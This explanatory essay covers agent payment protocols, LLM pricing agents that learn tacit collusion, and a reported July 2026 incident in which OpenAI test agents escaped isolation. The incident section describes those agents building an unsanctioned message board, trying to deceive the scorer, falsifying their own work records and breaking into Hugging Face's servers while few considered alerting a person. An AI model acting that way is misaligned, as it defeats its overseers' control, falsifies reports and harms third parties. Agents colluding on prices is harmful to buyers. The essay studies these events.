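Using an arbiter removes the advantage of a more persuasive agent but not the incentive to bluff. A buyer who claims a ceiling of $940 pays $925 instead of $955. If the seller also bluffs and claims a floor of $950, they make no deal, although both would have gained from one. Both sides also have to agree to use the arbiter, and the side with the better model has less reason to.

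### What a binding purchase needs

The participants in Project Deal worked for the same company, which settled their accounts with gift cards. Strangers who trade through agents need proof that the buyer agreed to the purchase, a payment the seller can rely on, and some form of redress if something goes wrong.

Payment systems generally assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website, as *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* notes. Agents still often fail at this stage. In tests cited in El Observador's *Startup uruguaya Zapia le gana a ChatGPT en un ranking*, 25 shopping assistants attempted eight purchases each, and shops accepted only 28 of the 200 orders. (Some platforms also refuse to deal with agents at all.)

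AP2 is an open protocol for payments by agents. On 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land, Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for secure sign-in, and released version 0.2. The new version lets an agent pay while its owner is away. AP2's central idea is the mandate, which Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes as a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to do.

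Suppose the traveller wants her assistant to buy a flight to Lisbon while she is asleep. Under *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works like this:

1. The assistant drafts two "open" mandates that state her limits. The Checkout Mandate says what it may buy, here a return flight to Lisbon. The Payment Mandate says how it may pay, here up to 400 euros from one card.
2. A confirmation screen shows her these limits and she approves them. No language model may run this screen. The mandates include the assistant's cryptographic key, so that another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the job allows.
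3. The assistant chooses a flight, and the airline sends it a signed checkout with the ticket and the price.
4. The assistant signs two "closed" mandates for this one purchase. They contain a hash of the checkout, a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the price.
5. The company that holds her card details checks the payment mandates against her limits and releases a payment credential.
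6. The airline checks the checkout mandates in the same way. Its payment processor checks that the credential is for this purchase and takes the money.
7. The airline and the processor return signed receipts.

If she is awake, she can skip the open mandates and approve the final ticket and price herself.

Ordinary code has to make all these checks, even at a company that otherwise uses language models. A prompt injection might cause the assistant to try to buy a 900-euro ticket, but the purchase would fail at step 5. This is better than leaving approval to whatever the assistant's maker built in.

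The specification is weaker at preventing the reuse of mandates. It forbids an assistant from using an open mandate for a second purchase unless the assistant has received a rejection for the first. This rule relies on the assistant to comply, but the specification elsewhere treats the assistant as a potential attacker, so the other companies would need to watch for reuse themselves.

AP2 could also handle the "refundable" problem, but only if an extension to the protocol defines a refund condition, the data it needs and a procedure for checking it.

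If the traveller disputes the purchase, the mandates and receipts show what she approved and what each company received. AP2 doesn't specify how to resolve the dispute or how the assistant works out what she wants. If the assistant misunderstood her and she approved the limits without reading them closely, the evidence will count against her. The law is also unsettled. Legal IT Insider asks in *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* whether liability would fall on the organisation that deployed the agent, the AI provider or the person who wrote the agent's instructions.

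A mandate also doesn't ensure a good deal. Every check succeeds even if the assistant pays 399 euros for a ticket it could have bought for 250. The protocol also doesn't determine who gets the last seat when fifty assistants hold valid mandates for it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no current agent protocol solves this problem and that economists have long addressed it with auctions.

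### Hostile markets

Nobody in Project Deal had much reason to cheat. The participants were volunteers who would see one another at work the next day, and Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

Claude did much worse against people who set out to fool it. Late in 2025, Anthropic had it run a vending kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom with a starting balance of $1,000, according to Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money*. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. A minimum price enforced by ordinary code would have prevented most of these giveaways, just as AP2's limits protect a buyer.

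Agents also make bad deals when nobody is tricking them. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which expert sellers know more than their customers. Sellers often traded at a loss when they could have stayed out and earned nothing, and some customers kept coming back when they would have done better to stay away. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites earlier work in which bargaining agents overspent and agreed to unreasonable terms. The transaction-cost argument assumes that people make only the deals that benefit them. If agents can't walk away from bad deals, easier bargaining will produce more bad deals as well as more good ones.

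The dishonest sellers in Magentic Marketplace couldn't learn from experience. In a real market, a seller could try a thousand descriptions and keep the one that brought in the most orders, and that description might fool an assistant that had resisted the researchers' few tricks. Sellers' agents could also learn to keep prices high without deceiving anyone.

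## Pricing agents that learn to keep prices high

Suppose two airlines fly the same route, and each has an agent that sets its fares. The agents never exchange a message, but each can see the other's fares. If one cuts its fare, the other will probably match it, and both will earn less from about the same number of passengers. An agent that anticipates this has a reason to keep its fare high. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers hold prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. The competitive level here is the price at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price.

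### When restraint pays

Suppose each airline earns a daily profit of C = 10 (in thousands of euros) while both keep fares high, and N = 6 when they compete. An airline that undercuts the other earns D = 16 on the first day, but the two compete every day after that.

The better choice depends on δ, the weight an airline puts on tomorrow's profit compared with today's. At δ = 0.9, earning 10 tomorrow is worth 9 today, and earning it the day after is worth 8.1. Over an unlimited future, the two choices are worth:

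- restraint: C + δC + δ²C + … = C ÷ (1 − δ)
- undercutting: D + δN ÷ (1 − δ)

Restraint pays if the first total is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − N)

In the example, the threshold is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. At δ = 0.9, restraint is worth more than undercutting (100 against 70), but at δ = 0.5 it is worth less (20 against 22). For software that changes prices every hour, δ is well above the threshold, because profit an hour from now is worth almost as much as profit now.

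The threat of a price war works only if the other airline notices the cut. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend the condition to a competitor that detects a cut with probability ρ:

δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − C + ρ(C − N))

If the other airline notices only half the time, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 6 ÷ (6 + 0.5 × 4) = 0.75. Secret discounts therefore make tacit collusion harder to sustain.

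High prices can last when this condition holds, but sellers may never reach them. Two patient airlines that both expect a price war can keep competing indefinitely. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that repeated-game theory describes which outcomes are possible but doesn't predict which one a particular learning process will reach.

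### Learning algorithms and German petrol stations

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied agents that used Q-learning, a method of trial and error. Such an agent keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the prices in the last round. After each round it updates one entry:

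new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how quickly the agent learns. The agents consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it with a temporary price cut of its own, and then both gradually returned to high prices. This also happened when the sellers had different costs or there were more than two of them.

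It was less clear that companies would use such agents. Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, and competitors can exploit it. Keppo and colleagues trained similar agents until their preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Prices also depend on the choice of algorithm. Most of the standard learning algorithms that Bichler and colleagues tested ended up competing, although one called UCB kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself.

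Hammond and colleagues cite evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. No public list showed which stations used pricing software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Stations that choose to adopt may differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers used adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

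Margins rose only at stations with competitors. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and co-authors put the average increase at 9%. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when one station adopted the software, but they rose by 28% when both adopted it. A 28% rise would add 2.8 cents to a margin of 10 cents a litre.

Tacit collusion explains this pattern better than improved demand forecasting, which should also have helped stations without competitors. But the study measured margins rather than the algorithms' strategies, so it can't show whether the software had learned to punish price cuts or followed some simpler rule. It also doesn't show that any company broke the law.

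### Language models as pricing agents

A language model doesn't need to learn each market from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) first had five models set prices in a market with no competitor, and only GPT-4 reliably found the most profitable price. They then had pairs of GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds.

Each agent knew that a unit cost $1 to produce. It could see both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds, as well as notes it had written to itself in the previous round. It didn't know that its competitor was also a program, or that this formula determined its share of customers:

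share of seller i = exp((2 − pᵢ) ÷ 0.25) ÷ [1 + Σ exp((2 − pⱼ) ÷ 0.25)]

Here pᵢ is the seller's own price, the sum runs over all sellers, and the 1 represents the option of buying nothing. With two sellers, the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price, which maximises their combined profit, is $1.92.

Fish and colleagues wrote two versions of the instructions, both telling the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first added that it should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The second added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times and looked at the last 50 rounds of each run.

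Both versions produced prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged $1.69 with the second version. The first led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above $1.92, and to profits close to a monopolist's. Yet the second version gave the agents no new information. When the researchers asked whether a lower price usually sells more, agents with each version said yes 20 times out of 20.

The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, however, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's stated reasons also may not be its real ones. Fish and colleagues therefore went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 4 cents on average, and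 fell by about the same amount when the sentence was about undercutting. Planning to avoid a price war does seem to raise prices, but the 4-cent effect accounts for only a small part of the gap between $1.47 and what the agents charged.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test from the first version of their paper, using GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship, instead of GPT-4. The median price was $1.72, a little over halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

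The result varies with the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, gave the same two sets of instructions to DeepSeek-V3.1. The first set again led to higher prices than the second, but only 76% of runs with the first set ended above the competitive price. With the second set, the average price was below the competitive price.

### Few sellers, patient agents and identical models

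A sceptic could object that these experiments made collusion easy. They mostly had two sellers, which used the same model and had instructions to think about the long run. A busy air route may have half a dozen airlines with different software and financial pressures.

Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers. Their agents all used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters (a measure of model size) and were told to use δ = 0.95. In this table, the competitive and monopoly prices and the lowest δ that can sustain the monopoly price follow from the demand formula above.

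| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Lowest δ | Agents' price | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 0.39 | $1.80 | 73% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 0.49 | $2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 0.56 | $1.63 | 42% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 0.62 | $1.51 | 26% |

The last column shows how far the agents' price was along the range from the competitive price to the monopoly price. With three agents, the price reached the monopoly price, although $2.00 is also a round number that is easy to settle on. With five agents, prices did not settle within 1,000 rounds, and $1.51 is the average of the lowest price in the final round.

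Keppo and colleagues conclude that more sellers break up collusion, and report that prices were only 11% above the competitive level with four sellers and 3% with five. But they compare every market with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Prices were 23% above the competitive price for four sellers and about 15% above the competitive price for five. More sellers did weaken collusion, but by less than the paper suggests.

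The agents' δ of 0.95 was also well above the minimum in every row, so five sellers this patient could in theory have sustained the monopoly price. Their difficulty seems to have been finding a common price. Two agents took an average of 195 rounds to settle on one, and four took 542, or about 8 and 23 days at one price change an hour.

Extreme impatience had a large effect. Two agents told to care only about the current round charged the competitive price, and a patient agent paired with an impatient one settled about 10% above it. But few companies would tell an agent to ignore all future profit. When Fish and colleagues told agents only that earlier profit was preferable to later profit, the average price was $1.685, compared with $1.689 without that instruction.

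Differences between models offer weak protection against high prices. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) filled markets of four sellers with cheap models from four companies, and measured collusion by profit on a scale from 0% (the competitive level) to 100% (the monopoly level). Collusion reached 79% in markets with four Claude agents, 72% with four Gemini agents, and 24% with four DeepSeek agents. Markets with four GPT agents showed no collusion by this measure, but only because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that they lost customers, so buyers were hardly better off.

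On average, mixed markets were no less collusive than single-model markets. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than their members' single-model markets, and those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one agent of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. However, two GPT agents were enough to stop any market from settling.

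Gemini opened with the highest price. The others priced a few cents below it and sold more, so Gemini earned the least of the three models that colluded. Once prices had settled, it responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. This is hard to reconcile with the repeated-game explanation, in which sellers avoid undercutting because they expect punishment. These agents may keep prices high partly out of habit or a preference for stability.

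Mixing different types of algorithm kept prices closer to the competitive level than mixing language models did. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language-model agent with a Q-learning agent, prices never settled and ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. The Q-learning agent didn't respond to the language-model agent's attempts to hold a steady price.

How a company sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler and colleagues studied markets in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, so even a tiny price cut can be very profitable. Agents could still keep prices high when they chose a price every round after reading the full record of their competitors' prices. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents instead read a summary of their own profits and chose a range of prices, and a probability for each, to use over the next 25 rounds. An inspector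 who checked only the model and its instructions would miss this difference.

Collusion is therefore sensitive to conditions, as the sceptic says, but adding a third or fourth seller or mixing models doesn't reliably prevent it. A better reason for caution is that demand in these simulations usually stays fixed and sellers rarely enter or leave, which makes a steady price much easier to maintain than on a real air route.

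### What a shared protocol changes

The agents in these experiments couldn't message one another. When agents can, some agree on a price. In one simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the agents used their message channel from the first turn to fix a price of 15, and wrote about "mutual benefit" and avoiding price wars.

Agreeing to keep prices high doesn't guarantee higher profits. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers that could exchange messages asked for higher prices than sellers that couldn't, but earned less in total over 30 rounds, perhaps because they lost sales. The sellers that couldn't exchange messages stopped asking for more than the competitive price after the first ten rounds.

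A2A could give competing sellers' agents a channel of this kind, because it carries ordinary text. But an agreement made through A2A may leave a record at both companies. An investigator could demand both logs and compare them, so the companies would have to alter both in the same way to hide the agreement. Tacit collusion leaves no such record because it needs no messages.

A shared protocol can also make tacit collusion easier by making prices more visible. An airline's agent could pose as a traveller and ask a competitor's sales agent for a quote every minute. In the earlier example, if the chance of noticing a price cut rises from 50% to 100%, the threshold for δ falls from 0.75 to 0.6. Visibility also raised prices in experiments by Keppo and colleagues. Two agents settled 7% above the competitive price when only one could see the other's past prices, and 22% above it when both could.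 With a newer model, GPT-5-mini, prices were higher in both cases (42% and 57% above), but the gap was again 15 percentage points.

However, the same protocol lets travellers' assistants compare fares, so a small cut can win more customers. If undercutting then earned 20 a day instead of 16, the threshold would rise from 0.6 to (20 − 10) ÷ (20 − 6) = 0.71. But if assistants take the first offer they receive, as many did in Magentic Marketplace, airlines have little reason to undercut one another.

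### Competition law and the missing agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", a looser category in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing. Two airlines whose managers agree on fares break these laws even if software carries out the plan, but airlines that independently watch and match each other's fares generally don't.

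This gap would be hard to close. A court can order companies to stop discussing prices, but it can't sensibly order an airline to ignore its competitors' fares, because responding to them is also how competition brings prices down. High fares alone prove little, since they may reflect high costs.

It is also hard to say who is at fault. An owner may ask an agent only to maximise profit and never learn what strategy it adopted. Asking the agent may not help. Fish and colleagues show GPT-4 assuring a user that it wouldn't lead them to collude. In Lee's results for the three models that colluded, a rule that punished whoever raised the price first would fall on the seller that gained the least from collusion.

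US enforcement has concentrated on companies that share software and data. In 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Keppo and colleagues say the case targets information-sharing that enables coordination. Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data when recommending a rent, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. These limits would make it harder for landlords to track one another through the software, but they don't cover an agent that reads rents on public websites.

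The department has also warned companies not to blame their software. Daniel Glad, a senior official in criminal enforcement, said in a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The warning means companies should understand their pricing agents, but it doesn't make tacit collusion illegal.

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing methods that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data, public or private. It prohibits using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing someone into adopting a price the method recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to begin, because a complaint no longer needs to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. If two sellers separately chose the same language model to set prices, the model might count as a shared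 pricing method, but a court would still need evidence of an agreement or coercion.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat an algorithm, much like an employee, as under the control of the company that uses it. A company therefore can't escape liability by saying that an algorithm set the price. But EU law still lets companies adapt independently to what their competitors do, so it probably wouldn't cover two agents that had each learned from public prices.

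### Remedies tested in simulations

Warning the agents is the simplest remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Garra's experiments, a warning in the instructions lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Lee reports that in *Institutional AI* (2026), a ban in the instructions did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. Yet when Keppo and colleagues told two GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell to $1.04, barely above the $1 cost. Few companies would willingly give an agent an instruction that wiped out nearly all their profit, and a regulator might struggle to check whether they had.

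Garra also deducted expected damages from the agents' profits, which brought prices close to the competitive level. The penalty has to grow with the overcharge. In the economic model that inspired this test, a fixed fine has no effect on the price a cartel eventually charges, because the fine is the same however much the cartel overcharges. Outside a simulation, a court would need a legal basis for the damages and an estimate of the competitive price.

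The most effective remedy in Garra's tests was a third seller that set its prices at random. No real airline would do that, but the result fits the evidence that collusion is harder when there are more sellers and they are less predictable. Shared protocols could make it easier to encourage new sellers, and this approach also doesn't require anyone to prove that sellers agreed to keep prices high.

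## The Hugging Face incident: agents that coordinated without permission

The pricing agents in those simulations kept prices high without exchanging messages. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another improvised a message board and used it to send over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to set up the board or attack the company.

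OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the software protects. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on what the agents did and why. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, also covers the months before the attack and the company's response. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which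 is publicly available.

### From the first note to the public reports

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. More agents start leaving notes the next day. |
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access. |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to the shared service. |
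| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to the messages. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic from agents brings the service down. OpenAI finds the intrusion and rebuilds the service, which erases the messages. |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Isolation fails again, and agents start a new board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and posts them on the board. |
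| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others join the attack. |
| 12 July | Many agents stop running at about the same time, including all 11 main coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It informs Hugging Face on the 20th and the public on the 21st. |
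| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports. |

An OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board more than six weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond faster, and says the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't understood the significance of the agents' messages to each other. In early July, the company treated the problem as a break-in to one piece of software, repaired that software and resumed testing the next day.

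### Why the agents wanted to deceive the scorer

Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. These 198 are 22% of the tasks, but they made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

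Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have passed by submitting it, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. They spent the next few days trying to fool this check, which, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI did not run.

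The agents tried to swap their targets for easier ones, falsify their records and interfere with the scoring. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts. Some agents hoped that private datasets there would contain records of earlier test runs that revealed how the scorer worked.

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Fortune (2026) first reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI still gives that explanation. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Almost all (97) showed an interest in the scorer, but most (89) also wanted solutions or records of other attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail, and the two motives overlap so much that the accounts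 disagree less than they seem to.

### How the board grew

All the agents fetched software packages from the same internal service, which didn't keep their activity separate. Agents that were stuck searched the service for another way to pass and found traces of one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

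By the end of 13 July, the agents had used about 37,000 messages to share information or ideas and 19,000 to ask for something. They had used only about 3,800 for explicit coordination, such as claiming a job or telling others to wait. They had also sent more than 5,000 files, which they cut into pieces to fit the board's limit on message length.

Conventions spread as agents copied each other. On 9 July, the main list of messages had become unwieldy, so one agent created a personal mailbox, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently. Other agents used the second mailbox, and some copied its format for their own.

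Newly arrived agents often understood messages that seem far too short to make sense without context. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. An airline's agent and a traveller's assistant can't count on so much shared background.

### Assigning work and passing it on

About ten hours after one agent started the board, another arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The first agent decided to hand over its work and posted a file of notes on what it had tried and learned. The new agent thanked it, then began dividing the remaining problems among other agents.

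The successor sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Its share was about 10% across the periods when it was active. These figures are uncertain because they combine two ways of counting assignments.

Its influence went further than its own messages, because agents often split up a job and passed on the parts. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%. But even on its busiest day, other agents sent roughly four in five assignments. The orchestrator in Kim and colleagues' experiment on teams had far more control over who did what.

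When the attack began, different agents took the lead. One that had found a way to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers became an important coordinator, and others specialised in particular parts of the intrusion.

The group did things that a lone agent probably couldn't have done, but it didn't find a general way to fool the scorer during the period investigated. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Mistakes also spread through the board. One agent wrongly predicted when the next wave of system restarts would come, based on the gap between two earlier waves, and persuaded others to hurry their plans.

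### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Hundreds of agents using the same files and stolen access could easily undo one another's work. They began naming an "owner" for each shared resource and posting "hold", "stop" or "veto" to tell others to wait.

Sometimes this worked surprisingly well. One team had a rule that only the owner could replace a shared file. When the file disappeared and the owner didn't respond, another agent looked up how long the team had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the agent and left the new arrangement in place.

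In other cases the rules had little practical effect. One agent announced a risky step, gave everyone about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead because nobody had replied. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold.

Anyone could also post under any name. On 13 July, an agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that it hadn't intended. Agents then started signing important messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first published the key, but not that the publisher was who it claimed to be. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

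The agents improvised rough versions of some of the functions Kang and Diponegoro found missing from MCP and A2A, including a way to object, but they didn't build a way to bring in a person.

### Agents that gave up their own task

An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it never learns how the scorer handled that answer. One agent suggested that an agent close to finishing could leave behind a small program to report to the board when the scorer ran. The agent that did this gained nothing and risked failing its own task if the program malfunctioned.

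Several tried it. The successor later appointed recruiters to look for agents with little budget left and persuade them to run further experiments, sometimes putting considerable pressure on them. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." In another experiment, an agent volunteered for a step that might crash it permanently. It never reported back, and after about ten minutes the others warned everyone not to repeat the test.

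The agent that had proposed leaving programs behind prepared one itself, but deleted it minutes before submitting. It had calculated that the risk to its own score outweighed the benefit.

Wijk and colleagues describe this as altruism, and they noticed no agents that took from the board while leaving the general work to others. But many of the volunteers had less to lose than it seems, because they had already seen the flag that the group had worked out and assumed that the scorer would fail them for it. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early on the grounds that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

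The agents were also mostly copies of one model, which might have made cooperation easier. Hammond and colleagues suggest this about near-copies in the prisoner's dilemma. We can't tell from the incident whether agents with different models and owners would make the same sacrifices.

### Refusals and warnings

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. In their reasoning, they often acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside the task. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

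A few agents held back. One concluded that the activity was malicious and decided to avoid it. Another kept using stolen access but refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent, but dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). The veto shows that agents can restrain as well as encourage one another, although the agent that cast it had supplied the stolen credentials.

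Wijk and colleagues also searched all their records for agents that thought of alerting a person. They found between three and six, but none went on to do it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't part of their task. Others reasoned that they had no way to report, though they didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the board instead.

A clearly marked way to report problems might have helped the last two groups. It would probably have made little difference to most of the 700, who never considered reporting. But a single report on 9 or 10 July could have stopped the attack.

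### What the investigators could and couldn't check

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July, then for two more two-day visits in August. By the end of the second visit, they had records from about 285 agents, covering roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack. They first learned that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records on the third visit, when they had about 1,300 records, so a two-day investigation would have missed this.

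To test whether the final set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. They found the author or likely author of 99. But some records were missing sections, so the set covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

At least 96 records, or about 7%, contain faked entries, in which an agent appears to run one command but the record shows a different result. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The investigators saw no sign of a larger deception, but they would not have been able to detect a good enough fake.

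Many records ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had given a malicious change an innocent-looking label. The investigators can't rule out that it lied to them. The main counts are easier to trust than the accounts of motive, because an error in a count of messages is easier to catch than a charitable summary.

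There are also obvious reasons to question the investigation's independence. OpenAI supplied the data and about $400,000 of free computing, commented on the drafts, including their tone, and could remove anything that wasn't already public. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and withheld details such as how it had trained the research model. Wijk and colleagues admit that they were wary of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

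They answer that they took no payment, stand by their substantive claims, and have marked every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI also gave them more data each time they returned. This is a reasonable defence of their account of the agents' behaviour, since they could test how complete the data was.

The restricted scope is harder to defend. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked Wijk and colleagues to look only at 7 to 13 July. They put the start of the agreed period at 26 June, but nearly all their records date from 7 July or later. They didn't examine the earlier training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the company's response to the warnings. The detailed evidence on whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June comes from OpenAI itself, which is one argument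 for independent incident investigators.

### Withholding a protocol was not enough

OpenAI gave these agents no protocol for talking to one another, but in less than five days they developed ways to address messages, transfer files, claim work and sign instructions. Without a protocol, OpenAI also had no official channel to monitor.

This doesn't show that a protocol would have made the agents safer, because with A2A they might have organised the same attack sooner. It also doesn't show that isolation is useless, since the agents weren't isolated. They could all reach a service that let them see one another's activity.

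This was also a singular setting, so OpenAI had the authority to stop every agent at any time. But it had no one who both understood the messages and was clearly responsible for acting on them. OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning, and expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

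### A general tendency or one unusual set-up?

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Good evidence supports this reading. OpenAI had trained the research model specifically for persistence and for working with other agents. During that training, agents sometimes found unofficial ways to communicate and earned rewards for the results, which reinforced the behaviour. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply over one training run. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board.

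In OpenAI's tests after the incident, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. The tests did not measure how often such agents would start to communicate.

A low rate for each agent is also less reassuring when agents can share what they find. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way into another company's systems. With 20,000 agents working independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 86%. If that agent can post its method on a board, the others can use it without having to find their own. In July, one agent found both the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds followed within hours.

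Agents coordinated in a variety of situations, which suggests a general tendency. They had left notes for one another since May, at first about a missing file that had nothing to do with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol took part too, although OpenAI hadn't built it as an experiment in persistence. Wijk and colleagues add that other companies' agents have improvised message boards in other incidents. The board also returned two days after OpenAI erased it, but this is weaker evidence because the research model had trained while the earlier board existed.

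The unusual set-up probably explains the scale of the attack, but it explains the communication less convincingly. OpenAI believes that agents learned to improvise channels partly because it had trained them to cooperate through an official tool, and any developer that trains agents to work in teams could produce the same habit. Broken tasks are also common, and companies want persistent agents because they finish long jobs. However, most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched that week never joined the board. A more informative test would give several companies' models a mix of possible and impossible tasks and a shared service, then count how many leave notes for one another.

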